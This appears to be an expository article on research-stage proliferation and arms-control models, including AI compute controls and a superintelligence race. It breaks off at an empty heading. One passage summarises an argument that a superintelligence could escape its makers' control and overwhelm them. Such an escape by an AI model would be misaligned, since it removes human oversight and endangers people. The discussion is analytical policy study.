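# Proliferation Controls at the Research Stage of Military Technology, and Their Use for Artificial Intelligence

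## Proliferation control, arms control and the research stage

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon, or of the means to make it, to actors that did not have it. Most efforts to stop proliferation concern weapons that already exist. A smaller group starts at the research stage, when people can foresee a military use for some piece of science but no state yet has a working weapon. Physicists attempted this in 1939 and 1940 when they kept uranium results out of journals. Governments are attempting something similar for artificial intelligence (AI) by restricting exports of advanced computer chips. The stakes are highest for a disruptive capability, one that could shift the balance of power between states or defeat existing defences, because every state has a strong reason to get it first and to keep others from getting it.

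### Terms

Nonproliferation covers measures that keep a technology from spreading beyond those who already have it. The best-known example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Such measures need not restrict those who already have the technology. EUNPDC's *Theoretical foundations*, a course text of the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, treats this asymmetry between "haves" and "have nots" as inherent in nonproliferation and a continuing source of dispute.

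Arms control means agreed limits on the research, development, production, fielding or use of weapons, and these limits may also bind states that already have the weapons. The START I treaty of 1991, for instance, capped the deployed nuclear warheads of the United States and the Soviet Union, the two states that had the most. In such an agreement, the strong state gives something up because its rival does the same. This requires the rival's consent, whereas a state can practise nonproliferation alone by refusing to sell.

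Counterproliferation has the same aim as nonproliferation but relies on police, intelligence services and armed forces, which seize shipments, freeze assets, and sabotage or bomb plants. Israel's 1981 air strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the standard example.

Definitions of arms control and counterproliferation vary. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre 2023) defines arms control broadly enough to include the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to *Counterproliferation* (Fischer 2014), the CIA limits the term "counterproliferation" to weapons of mass destruction, while the FBI also applies it to other technology. It is useful to keep arms control separate from nonproliferation, because a leading state can want nonproliferation for a technology but refuse arms control for it.

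### What can be controlled, and when

A technology passes, roughly, through research, development, spread and deployment. During research, the thing to control is mostly knowledge, held in papers and in people's heads. Authors and editors can withhold results, and governments can classify them, choose whom to fund, and restrict where scientists work. Development also requires physical inputs, such as enriched uranium for a bomb or specialised chips for an advanced AI system. If few suppliers can provide such an input, it is a chokepoint, and whoever controls it can control the technology. When the technology is ready to spread, governments can use export law and interdiction to stop transfers of finished systems and their parts. At deployment, they can only limit how many weapons a state fields, where it puts them and how it uses them.

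In practice, the order is less tidy. In Fischer's account of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist behind a worldwide trade in nuclear parts, knowledge, people and equipment moved together. Khan worked in the European uranium-enrichment industry, where lax security let him see secret centrifuge plans. In 1975 he returned home with that knowledge and the names of the firms that made the components. Earlier nuclear programmes had relied on home development, recruited scientists, help from another state, diversion from civilian reactors, or espionage. Khan instead bought parts on the open market, using middlemen, front companies and false destinations. Controls on whole weapons would have caught none of this, because no whole weapons were being shipped.

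Military technology also spreads at every stage of its development. Publishing a research result transfers the means to make a weapon, even if neither the author nor the reader has a weapon in mind.

### Who enforces, and at which stage

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) classifies possible regimes by the stage at which they mainly act and by who enforces them. It uses three stages and treats research as part of development.

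| Stage | Professions and firms enforce | States enforce | An international body enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Scientists set limits on research and shun those who break them | States cap a technology and retaliate against states that do not | An agency monitors development and ensures compliance |
| Proliferation | Norms on what to publish | Export controls, rewards and penalties keep outsiders out | One body holds the technology and deters others from entering |
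| Deployment | Voluntary standards of good practice | Binding national standards for use | International rules for use |

Their model for the top left cell is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) after a moratorium on the work. The only precedent for the international monopoly in the middle row is a failed American plan of 1946 to put all dangerous nuclear activity under one world authority.

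Which cell is available depends on how much control the actors want at a given stage and how much they can impose, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call the demand for governance and its supply. People who think a technology is very dangerous want control early, because an early barrier leaves more chances to stop a problem later. Those who think the benefits outweigh the dangers would rather leave research alone and regulate use.

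Whether supply can be controlled at a given stage depends on whether that stage has a controllable input and on how many actors need watching. Training an advanced AI model takes far more computing power than running one, so a regime that targets developers has fewer parties to police than one that targets users. This favours acting early, but Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that development is harder to monitor than deployment and that violations at that stage are harder to undo. A state that has already developed a weapon can deploy it fairly quickly if it sees a rival do so, whereas a state that discovers a rival's secret research programme may have to start from nothing.

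Who should enforce the rules depends on the rewards for breaking them. Professional norms can be enough if everyone gains from a common standard and only has to agree on which one. They are too weak in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by defecting whatever the others do. The Asilomar conference could rely only on professional rewards and punishments, which didn't affect anyone outside the profession. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that such norms can influence research at the margin but will fail if a discovery is expected to give its first owner a large military advantage or a fortune.

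### The veil of ignorance

A state's demand for governance also depends on where it thinks it stands in the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of a "veil of ignorance". Rawls thought that people choosing rules for a society without knowing their own place in it would protect the worst off, since any of them might turn out to be the worst off. Likewise, a state that cannot tell whether it will win a technology race has reason to accept a regime that limits the race and reduces the harm to the losers. As it grows confident of winning, it wants less governance, or it shifts from arms control toward nonproliferation, which restricts who may acquire the technology.

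Ignorance of who will win is not enough to make both sides prefer a limit. Losing must also hurt more than winning helps, or the race itself must reduce both sides' payoffs. Suppose, as an invented example, that winning is worth 10 to a state, losing is worth −20, and an agreed limit is worth 0 to both sides. A state that puts its chance of winning at *p* expects 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) from racing, which is negative whenever *p* is below two-thirds. Two evenly matched states therefore both prefer the limit, but a state that rates its chances at 90 per cent expects 7 from racing and refuses. If losing were worth −10 instead, the threshold would fall to one-half, and two rivals whose chances add up to one could never both gain from the limit.

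This calculation depends on what each state believes about its chances, so two evenly matched states will both race if each puts its chances at 70 per cent. Leaders do misjudge their rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that President Truman insisted the Soviet Union would "never" build a bomb, although the physicist Robert Oppenheimer advised that it soon would.

The veil-of-ignorance argument covers only one of two kinds of doubt that are common at the research stage. Doubt about one's own prospects may favour restraint, but doubt about what a rival is doing works against it. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves cite research that finds the inability to observe arming to be a primary driver of arms races.

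### The Collingridge dilemma

Early uncertainty may make states more willing to accept limits, but it also makes it harder to know what to limit. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the classic statement of this problem in 1980, which *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reproduces. He argued that society can control a technology early in its life but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow".

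The late half of Collingridge's dilemma, the difficulty of controlling an established technology, is worse for a weapon than for, say, a pollutant. Collingridge worried about industries and habits that grow up around a technology and resist change. With military technology, regulators who act late find it already held by actors who are, as Emery-Xu and colleagues put it, less willing and less able to accept regulation, and whom domestic law does not reach.

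Arms control can also fail when it comes early. European powers outlawed poison gas before the First World War, but only gas released from projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre note that Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, was technically permissible because the gas came out of canisters. The drafters had foreseen the danger of gas but not how it would be delivered. Lamberth and Scharre still see an advantage in acting early, because a ban may be easier to agree on while armed forces do not yet rely on the weapon for defence.

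*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that the dilemma is real but far from insurmountable. It examines three scares over scientific research: recombinant DNA, experiments that make lethal flu viruses more transmissible, and particle colliders. In each case very little was known about the risk, but control was unusually strong because the research depended on public money and formal review, and because the researchers formed small, well-connected networks. In both biological cases the work stopped for a time while experts assessed it. The article acknowledges that these successes are contestable, since a lucky gamble looks the same as good management. It also classes AI as a weakly defined technology, meaning that the name covers so many activities that a rule can easily cover too much or too little.

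Collingridge's own answer, as Genus and Stirling stress, was to prefer decisions that people can correct later and to keep several options open. Applied to proliferation, this supports early secrecy, because a scientist can publish a withheld paper later but can't recall a published one. However, the effects of secrecy on rivals are harder to reverse, because rivals may have started their own programmes in the meantime.

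### Four effects on a later race

An early control can have four effects on the race that follows, and anyone interpreting evidence about such a control has to consider all four.

1. It delays rivals. A state that cannot read the results or buy the equipment has to repeat the work. How much that is worth depends on what the leader does with the time. Of the Osirak strike, and of the US-Israeli cyber operation against Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz around 2010, EUNPDC judges that such measures may slow a programme for a while but are unlikely to have a lasting effect.

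2. It reduces their number. Some states never start, and others give up. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 states could have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. EUNPDC credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A president's warning is a poor baseline, though, and Emery-Xu and colleagues give much of the credit to the security guarantees that great powers offered to states that complied.

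3. It pushes rivals to build their own supply. Emery-Xu and colleagues make this point about American chip controls, which draw their force from foreign firms' dependence on American design software. The controls may weaken as others write alternatives. Once a substitute exists, the chokepoint is gone, and it may be gone for the next technology as well.

4. It hides who is racing. Papers and open purchases are among the signs from which outsiders infer a programme, and a control that stops them also removes the signs. Buyers who face an embargo go underground, as Khan's did. South Africa, by the account of Emery-Xu and colleagues, built nuclear weapons entirely undetected.

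A control benefits the state that imposes it by delaying rivals and leaving fewer of them, but it can also harm that state if rivals learn to supply themselves or hide their work. Because these harms can take years to appear, a control may look successful for a long time. Evidence of delay alone does not show whether the later race became any safer.

### The three inputs of AI

AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses. Its three main inputs are algorithms, data and computing power ("compute"). Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that some of these are much easier to control than others.

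Algorithms are the methods by which a system learns. They are easy to copy and steal, and many people have the skill to devise them. They also resemble speech, so a US ban on sharing them could conflict with the First Amendment. There is one precedent for going further, the "born secret" doctrine, which treats ideas for building nuclear weapons as classified even if someone works them out without access to secrets. Its constitutionality is unsettled.

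Data, the examples a system learns from, poses much the same problem because copying it costs almost nothing. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that if the best systems come to need large amounts of specialised data, the cost of collecting it could keep most competitors out.

Emery-Xu and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model in 2024 at on the order of 100 million dollars. Training also took large numbers of advanced chips from a narrow supply chain. At the time they wrote, only the Dutch firm ASML made the machines that print the finest circuits on those chips. Because chips are physical objects, officials can count them, trace them and stop them at a border. For these reasons, Emery-Xu and colleagues think the physical basis of AI may be easier to regulate than that of nuclear weapons was.

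Lamberth and Scharre are much less hopeful. They compare AI to electricity and doubt that anyone could "bottle up" such a diffuse technology. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different targets. Nobody can keep AI in general from spreading, but it is an open question whether a few states could keep the most demanding training runs to themselves, and for how long.

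Two things shorten that time. First, better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given result. If the requirement halved only once a year, a state could after two years achieve the same result with a quarter of the chips, so a fixed limit on chips becomes less effective over time. Second, the finished product is software. Building a second bomb requires more scarce material, but a trained model is a file that is expensive to produce and cheap to copy and run. A state that steals a model, or downloads an open-weight one (whose trained parameters the developer has released to everyone), can use it without owning the chips that trained it.

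## Models of when rival states keep to a limit

No authority above the states can enforce a limit on research, so the states have to keep to it on their own. Game theorists study such situations by giving each state a number, called a payoff, for each outcome and asking what a state that wants the highest payoff would do. Much of the disagreement over whether rivals could both abstain from a technology is about which of two simple games describes their situation.

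### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Two states, A and B, each choose between racing for a capability and restraint, which means not pursuing it even though they could. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state most prefers to race alone, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual racing, and finally restraint while the other races. The payoffs below are invented but follow that order, with A's payoff first in each cell.

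| | B abstains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B abstains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by abstaining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by abstaining. A therefore races whatever it believes about B, and B reasons the same way, so both end up with 1 when both could have had 3. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices in which neither side could gain by changing only its own choice. Trust doesn't help, because a state certain that its rival will abstain still does better by racing.

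The trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt, differs in one respect: mutual restraint is better for a state than racing alone. The older name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each could catch a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on superintelligent AI, use these payoffs:

| | B abstains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
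| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Katzke and Futerman's own table lists the two one-sided outcomes the other way round, and describes a trust dilemma only if the column player's payoff comes first.) This game has two equilibria, one in which both states abstain and one in which both race, because each state prefers to do what it expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman take the idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis, whose *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* starts from the observation that without an international sovereign, even states content with the status quo have trouble reaching their goals.

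How much trust the game requires depends on the payoffs. Suppose A thinks B will abstain with probability *q*. Abstaining is then worth 10*q* to A and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so A abstains if *q* is only slightly above one-ninth. But if the payoffs were 4 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for abstaining alone, A would rank the outcomes in the same order but abstain only if *q* were above two-thirds. Restraint is therefore possible in a trust dilemma, but it may still be unlikely.

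### Repeated play and the detection lag

States can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma because they deal with each other repeatedly. If each side responds to cheating by racing from then on, a state has to weigh the gain from cheating now against the harm from the race that would follow. How much it can gain before others respond depends on the detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and its discovery by others.

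Each state gets a payoff of *r* per period when both show restraint, *p* when both race, and *t* while it cheats undetected, where *t* > *r* > *p*. The other side discovers cheating after *L* periods, and both then race forever. Each state values a payoff one period away at a fraction *d* (the discount factor) of the same payoff today.

A state that keeps to the limit gets *r* in every period, which is worth *r*/(1 − *d*) in total. A state that cheats gets *t* for *L* periods and *p* ever after, which is worth

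[*t*(1 − *d*ᴸ) + *p* *d*ᴸ] / (1 − *d*).

Restraint holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) and rearranging gives

*d*ᴸ ≥ (*t* − *r*)/(*t* − *p*).

In the first table, *r* = 3, *p* = 1 and *t* = 5, so the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If *d* is 0.9, the limit holds only if the lag is at most 6 periods, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. The total payoff from keeping to the limit is then 30, while the total from cheating is 28.7 with a lag of 6 periods and 30.9 with a lag of 7.

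Now suppose that in each undetected period, secret work also has a one-in-ten chance of producing a decisive breakthrough worth 50, which adds an expected gain of 5. Then *t* rises to 10 and the right-hand side rises to 7/9, or about 0.78. Since 0.9² is 0.81 and 0.9³ is 0.73, the longest tolerable lag falls from 6 periods to 2.

These numbers are only illustrative, and a period could be a month or a year, but the direction of each effect carries over. A larger payoff from secret success requires faster detection. More patient states can tolerate slower detection. With the original payoffs, the limit survives a lag of 13 periods if *d* is 0.95, but only 3 if *d* is 0.8. A more damaging race also allows slower detection, since it makes the punishment worse. If open racing gave each state a payoff of −5 per period instead of 1, the tolerable lag would be 15 periods.

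In a trust dilemma, *t* is smaller than *r*, so neither side gains from cheating and the condition holds at any lag. Inspection serves to reassure each side that the other hasn't started to race out of fear.

### When the victim of cheating cannot retaliate

The calculation above assumes that a cheated state can still race effectively once it finds out. The political scientist James Fearon (2011) rejects that assumption in a draft paper, *Arming and Arms Races*. He objects that prisoner's dilemma models of arms races leave out the option of using the weapons. A state that falls behind may lose a war and so be unable to punish the cheater.

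In his model, two states decide in each period whether to build a unit of arms, observe what the other has built, and then decide whether to attack. Arms carry over from one period to the next. In the simplest version, an attack succeeds if the attacker has some fixed multiple of the defender's arms, and the loser disappears. States that value conquest enough to pay for the weapons then build up to the lowest level at which neither could win by secretly building one more unit than the other. If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, that level is one unit each, because a state that cheated would have only two to one. If an attacker needs only one and a half to one, the level is three units each, because a state that cheated could win from two units each, with three to two, but would have only four to three from three units each. The states have to build more arms as the required ratio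 gets closer to one.

On Fearon's account, states cannot hold to any level below the stable one, so negotiators have nothing better to agree on. Arms control still has smaller uses, such as coordinating cuts after the stable level has dropped, or monitoring that limits how much a state can build before others notice. Such monitoring lowers the level at which both states can safely stop, because it gives a state that cheats a smaller head start.

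This counts against a complete ban, because when the limit is zero, a single unit gives an overwhelming relative advantage. The objection applies less directly to the research stage, because Fearon's units are usable weapons, while a secret period of early research may yield only a promising measurement, which cannot win a war. His objection therefore has less force as long as the breakout time (the time a violator needs to reach the forbidden capability) exceeds the detection lag by enough for others to respond. Breakout time shrinks as the science matures, until inspectors can no longer detect a violation early enough for others to respond.

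Fearon also considers a state that wants conquest facing one that wants only security. Neither state is certain to race or to abstain. In his five numerical examples, peace follows in 97 to 99 per cent of cases because the security-seeking state arms at once and the other does not. The security-seeking state usually ends up with more weapons, which is a problem for a treaty that sets the same limit for both.

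Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, models how a country's position in a race to develop a new weapon affects its research spending. She finds that states can introduce treaties limiting research only early in a race, before any major breakthrough. This fits the veil-of-ignorance argument, since a breakthrough shows who is ahead. In her model, countries spend more when they are level, both sides intensify their efforts when the follower catches up, and the leader outspends the follower. Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, gives the Strategic Defense Initiative as an example of what can be at stake. This American missile-defence programme of the 1980s might have devalued the Soviet nuclear arsenal if it had succeeded.

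If rivals do put in the most effort when they are level, a control that keeps a rival well behind may calm a race, but one that provokes the rival into catching up will intensify it. A government can't tell from Koubi's result which effect its control will have.

### Safety, decisiveness and what rivals know

A race can also harm both sides without a war, because haste causes accidents. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this for AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalised their model to two states racing for any powerful and dangerous technology.

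Each state has a fixed research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety. The winner uses the technology. This goes well with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise a disaster strikes both states. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus "enmity" if its rival wins safely. Enmity is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a state minds losing.

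Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that the better performer is certain to win. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of this case, a leader that knows its rival's capability sets its safety equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose more safety, the laggard could profit by cutting corners and overtaking it. The danger in this model therefore comes from having a rival close behind. If enmity is 0.9, a lead of 0.45 allows a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.09 allows a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. With a lead of 0.9 or more, there is no chance of disaster.

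Emery-Xu and colleagues include luck in their model. They call a race decisive if small leads in performance bring large gains in the probability of winning. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when their decisiveness parameter is 1, and 88 per cent of the time when it is 10. They expect decisiveness to be low in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high once that is clear.

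They then compare three states of knowledge: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or each knows both. In the first two cases, greater decisiveness always raises the risk of disaster, unless the risk is zero. In the third, they prove only that the risk is higher at the highest extreme of decisiveness than at the lowest. Knowing neither capability is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own, because a state that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting corners would help it.

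Whether rivals are safer knowing each other's capabilities depends on decisiveness. States that discover a wide gap have less reason to cut safety, while states that discover they are close cut it drastically. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, private knowledge is more dangerous when decisiveness is below about 6, and public knowledge is more dangerous above that. The difference nearly disappears in the extreme case where the better performer always wins, for which their formulas give about a 49 per cent chance of disaster under both conditions in the same example.

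Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities is best early in a race and secrecy is best near the finish. Their model fixes each state's capability in advance, so learning how strong a rival is never helps a state to build anything. In practice, a published experiment can reveal both how far a laboratory has got and how it got there. The model therefore cannot be used to weigh the calming effect of openness against the spread of know-how, and its results do not settle whether early secrecy is useful as a proliferation control. The model also gives neither state the option of staying out of the race, an omission Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge, so the results concern only how carefully states race.

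In one extension of the model, the eventual loser can also cause a disaster, for instance by running dangerous tests of its own. This raises the risk whatever the states know about each other. Each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care. The added risk gives even states that are not developing the technology some reason to want few developers.

The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues give illustrate their model more than they test it. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted, without public proof, of mass-producing long-range missiles, and US Air Force analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this mistaken belief led to the American build-up, and that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented it. But by 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet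 Union had 4, and it still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Most of the build-up came after the mistake had been corrected, so the mistake can't be the main explanation. The space race fits the model better, because each side knew that the other had a satellite programme. President Eisenhower gave the American programme little priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months.

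### The argument that a race to superintelligence defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman apply the trust dilemma to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to build it imply that racing is irrational.

The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the state that builds it first a decisive military advantage, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, among others, has argued. Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would have to come suddenly, since rivals could match gradual progress, and that it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. They do not defend the assumption. Their argument does not apply to someone who rejects it, and that person may still want to compete for economic strength or a general lead in technology.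 Katzke and Futerman treat such competition as a different policy, but a rival that sees data centres being built may be unable to tell which policy they serve.

Next, they assume that states are rational, know what superintelligence would mean, and put their own survival first. This assumption, called "defensive realism", leaves out any wish to dominate. The omission matters because a state that values supremacy for its own sake, like Fearon's conquest-seeking state, may prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

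Katzke and Futerman conclude from these assumptions that an American project could lead to war. A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was complete. They see only three reasons why the rival might not attack. It might not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race is close and leaves no time for safety. Spying would not solve the problem either, because rivals keep pace if it works and have more reason to attack if it fails.

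Katzke and Futerman concede that attacking the United States could be as fatal to a rival as losing to it if the attack led to full-scale nuclear retaliation. But they think a rival might believe it could keep a limited strike, perhaps a cyber attack, from escalating. They cite a war game in which the states that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence of how governments would act, because players in a war game don't have to live with the results.

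The second danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain what the system does. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general. They argue that the case for racing makes it worse. A system that could overwhelm the great powers' armed forces would also be a mortal threat to its makers if it escaped them, and the sudden leap that gives it this power would leave little time to develop new controls. Competition also draws resources away from safety, as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. This seems to me their strongest step,

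 since it follows from the size and suddenness of the supposed advantage and needs no guess about how a rival will behave. It gives no figure for the risk, though, and a government that thinks the risk small may accept it.

The third danger is to the winner's own political system. Whoever controlled a superintelligence that could defeat foreign armies would also have overwhelming power at home, and a project run fast and in secret would escape public oversight. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect. But that wouldn't necessarily harm the people who decide whether to race. Some of them might expect to hold that power themselves, and an autocrat already rules without democratic checks.

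Adding up the three dangers, Katzke and Futerman hold that each state would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect because the good equilibrium is so much better than the bad one. The more relevant comparison is between how much a state loses by racing against a rival that abstains and how much it loses by abstaining against a rival that races. If the payoff for racing alone in their table rises from 2 to 9.5, the gap between the equilibria stays the same, but the trust a state needs in its rival's restraint rises from one-ninth to two-thirds.

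One of their own examples supports this. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't, and regards both outcomes as equally bad. Katzke and Futerman accept that a realist state would then build superintelligence. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident of Chinese restraint, which is a demanding standard for inspectors to meet.

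Finally, Katzke and Futerman claim that states could verify a ban on superintelligence, although they could not verify one on AI in general. They rely on Vaynman and Volpe, who argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that dual-use technology creates a dilemma for cooperation. As Katzke and Futerman summarise them, agreements work best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology isn't deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces. They argue that a superintelligence project would meet these conditions because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with much less computing power.

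### Assumed payoffs and single actors

Each of these results depends on payoffs that the modeller chose. If racing alone were worth 11 in Katzke and Futerman's table instead of 2, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma and their conclusion would no longer hold. Which value is more realistic depends on how likely accidents and wars are and how much supremacy is worth. Supporters and opponents of racing disagree about these questions, and the models can only show what follows from each side's answers.

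The historical record provides little basis for choosing the models' numerical values. Fearon notes that studies covering many cases typically count between 20 and 30 arms races involving major powers from 1816 to the end of the Cold War. Most of the quantities in the models, such as enmity or decisiveness, also have no agreed measure, so an analyst who knows how a race ended can usually find values that fit.

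The models also treat each state as a single actor with one set of preferences. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies care less about disasters than democracies do, and find that this makes races more dangerous, partly because a democracy facing an autocratic rival cuts its own safety in response. But each government in their model still has a single view. In practice, a scientist who wants to publish and a ministry that wants a weapon face different rewards, and a limit that suits the country as a whole may suit neither of them.

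## Models of the leading state's choice between denying and sharing technology

A state that is ahead in a technology (the leader) can do more than race or abstain. It can deny the technology to the state behind it (the laggard), attack before the laggard catches up, share part of what it knows in return for restraint, or try to convince the laggard that it has nothing to fear. Every option except denial depends on a promise that someone will later be tempted to break. A promise is credible if others believe that the state will keep it, usually because keeping it will still be in the state's interest.

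### What denial buys

Denying technology to a follower slows it only to the extent that it was learning from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI, estimates this effect with a model in which the follower starts six months behind. At first, the follower gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion, meaning what spreads to it from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. On those numbers, a leader that could stop all diffusion would initially cut the follower's pace to about a fifth of what it had been. This would achieve much less against a follower that had nearly caught up.

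Delaying a rival is worth more if the leading state's advantage is self-reinforcing. RAND, a research organisation, modelled the gaps between two economies in technology quality, intensity of deployment and hardware to find when a temporary lead becomes a lasting limit on the rival. But hardware controls become less effective as algorithms improve. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), widely accessible hardware is likely to be enough to build superintelligence in the long run.

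### Attacking before the laggard catches up

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, ask when a state with a new weapon will attack one that is trying to copy it. In their model, two states bargain over a benefit worth 1 per period. One proposes a division, and the other accepts it, rejects it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole benefit from then on, and both sides bear losses from the destruction in every period. If there is no war, the state without the weapon may acquire it before the next period and can then demand a larger share.

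The laggard would like to promise not to make that demand, but the promise isn't credible, since the laggard would gain by breaking it once armed. The most it can offer is to give up the whole benefit until then. If even that leaves the leader worse off than fighting, the leader attacks. Rearranged, Bas and Coe's condition for war is

*s* × *d*/(1 − *d*) × (*P*₁ − *P*₂ − *C*) > 1 − *P*₁ + *c*.

Here *s* is the laggard's chance of acquiring the weapon in each period and *d* is the discount factor. *P*₁ is the leader's chance of winning a war while it alone has the weapon, and *P*₂ is its chance once both have it. War costs the leader *c* per period and both sides together *C*. The left side is the future loss the leader can expect to prevent by fighting, minus the costs of war. The right side is what the leader gives up now by fighting when it could have had the whole benefit.

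Suppose, with invented numbers, that *P*₁ is 0.9, *P*₂ is 0.5, *d* is 0.9 and war costs each side 0.1 per period. The leader attacks if the laggard's chance of getting the weapon is above 11 per cent per period. If war costs each side 0.15, the threshold rises to 28 per cent. If it costs each side 0.2, the two sides' combined costs equal the shift in power, and the leader never attacks.

Patience makes war more likely in this model because a patient leader cares more about the advantage it is going to lose. If *d* is 0.95 in the first example, the threshold falls from 11 per cent to about 5 per cent. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, patience helps states keep to a limit because they care more about later punishment.

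The laggard's chance of success usually grows as its research advances. Bas and Coe show that a leader may then wait, because it prefers to put off the costs of war until the danger is near. Suppose the chance starts at 2 per cent and rises by 2 points each period, and the leader can attack in any period. In the first example, the leader would wait for five periods and attack in the sixth. By then, the laggard would have had a 27 per cent chance of getting the weapon first.

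This gives the laggard a reason to hide its progress. A leader that could see everything would strike when the laggard was about to succeed. If it sees little, the laggard's success could come in any of many years, and the risk in any one year may seem too small to justify a strike. Secrecy about a weapons programme can therefore prevent a war while making the weapon more likely to spread. Denying technology also makes an attack less attractive, since it lowers *s*, but only if the leader believes its controls are working.

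Bas and Coe use the model to ask why President Truman didn't attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had the bomb. In June 1946, Truman wrote himself a note that included the words "drop one on Stalin". Most explanations are based on how difficult and damaging a war would have been. The United States had demobilised most of its forces, had few bombs, and knew too little about the Soviet nuclear programme to hit it precisely. Some historians add that Americans would have rejected an unprovoked attack as immoral.

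Bas and Coe reply that unreadiness needs an explanation too. The United States rearmed in about two years after the Soviet test of 1949, and could have done so from 1946. They suggest that it waited because it thought it had time. American intelligence expected a Soviet test most likely by 1953, with a low chance of one in 1951 or 1952. Analysts didn't know how far Soviet spies had penetrated the American programme. Some also wrongly believed that the United States had cornered the market in fissile material, the fuel for a bomb, and their trust in this chokepoint helped make the 1949 test a surprise.

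Their explanation is plausible, but they concede that the model cannot show whether low expectations of Soviet success were needed to explain American hesitation. A government that thought war too costly would also have left its army unprepared.

War can also begin at the research stage, before either side has the weapon. A state that expects its rival to succeed first may prefer to fight while the odds are still tolerable. Suppose each side would have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today, and being the only side with the weapon would raise that chance to 90 per cent. If one side has a 30 per cent chance of acquiring the weapon in the next period and the other has a 5 per cent chance, the weaker researcher expects its chance of winning to fall by an average of 10 percentage points over that period.

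Bas and Coe illustrate this with the Six-Day War of 1967. Israel was much closer than Egypt to building a nuclear bomb, so Egypt had a reason to strike. One recent interpretation is that Israel attacked because it feared a strike on its nuclear site at Dimona. Historians dispute this, so the case shows only that the mechanism is possible.

They expect such wars to be rare when states know little about the next technology, because most new technologies change the balance of power only modestly. War becomes more likely once states know what the next technology is and how much it will change the balance. Denial can then make the laggard more likely to attack, because slowing only the laggard makes the expected shift more one-sided.

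The model assumes that the laggard keeps trying and that the two sides cannot monitor an agreement well enough to enforce it, so it can't show whether an agreement would have served the leader better than waiting or attacking.

### Sharing in return for restraint

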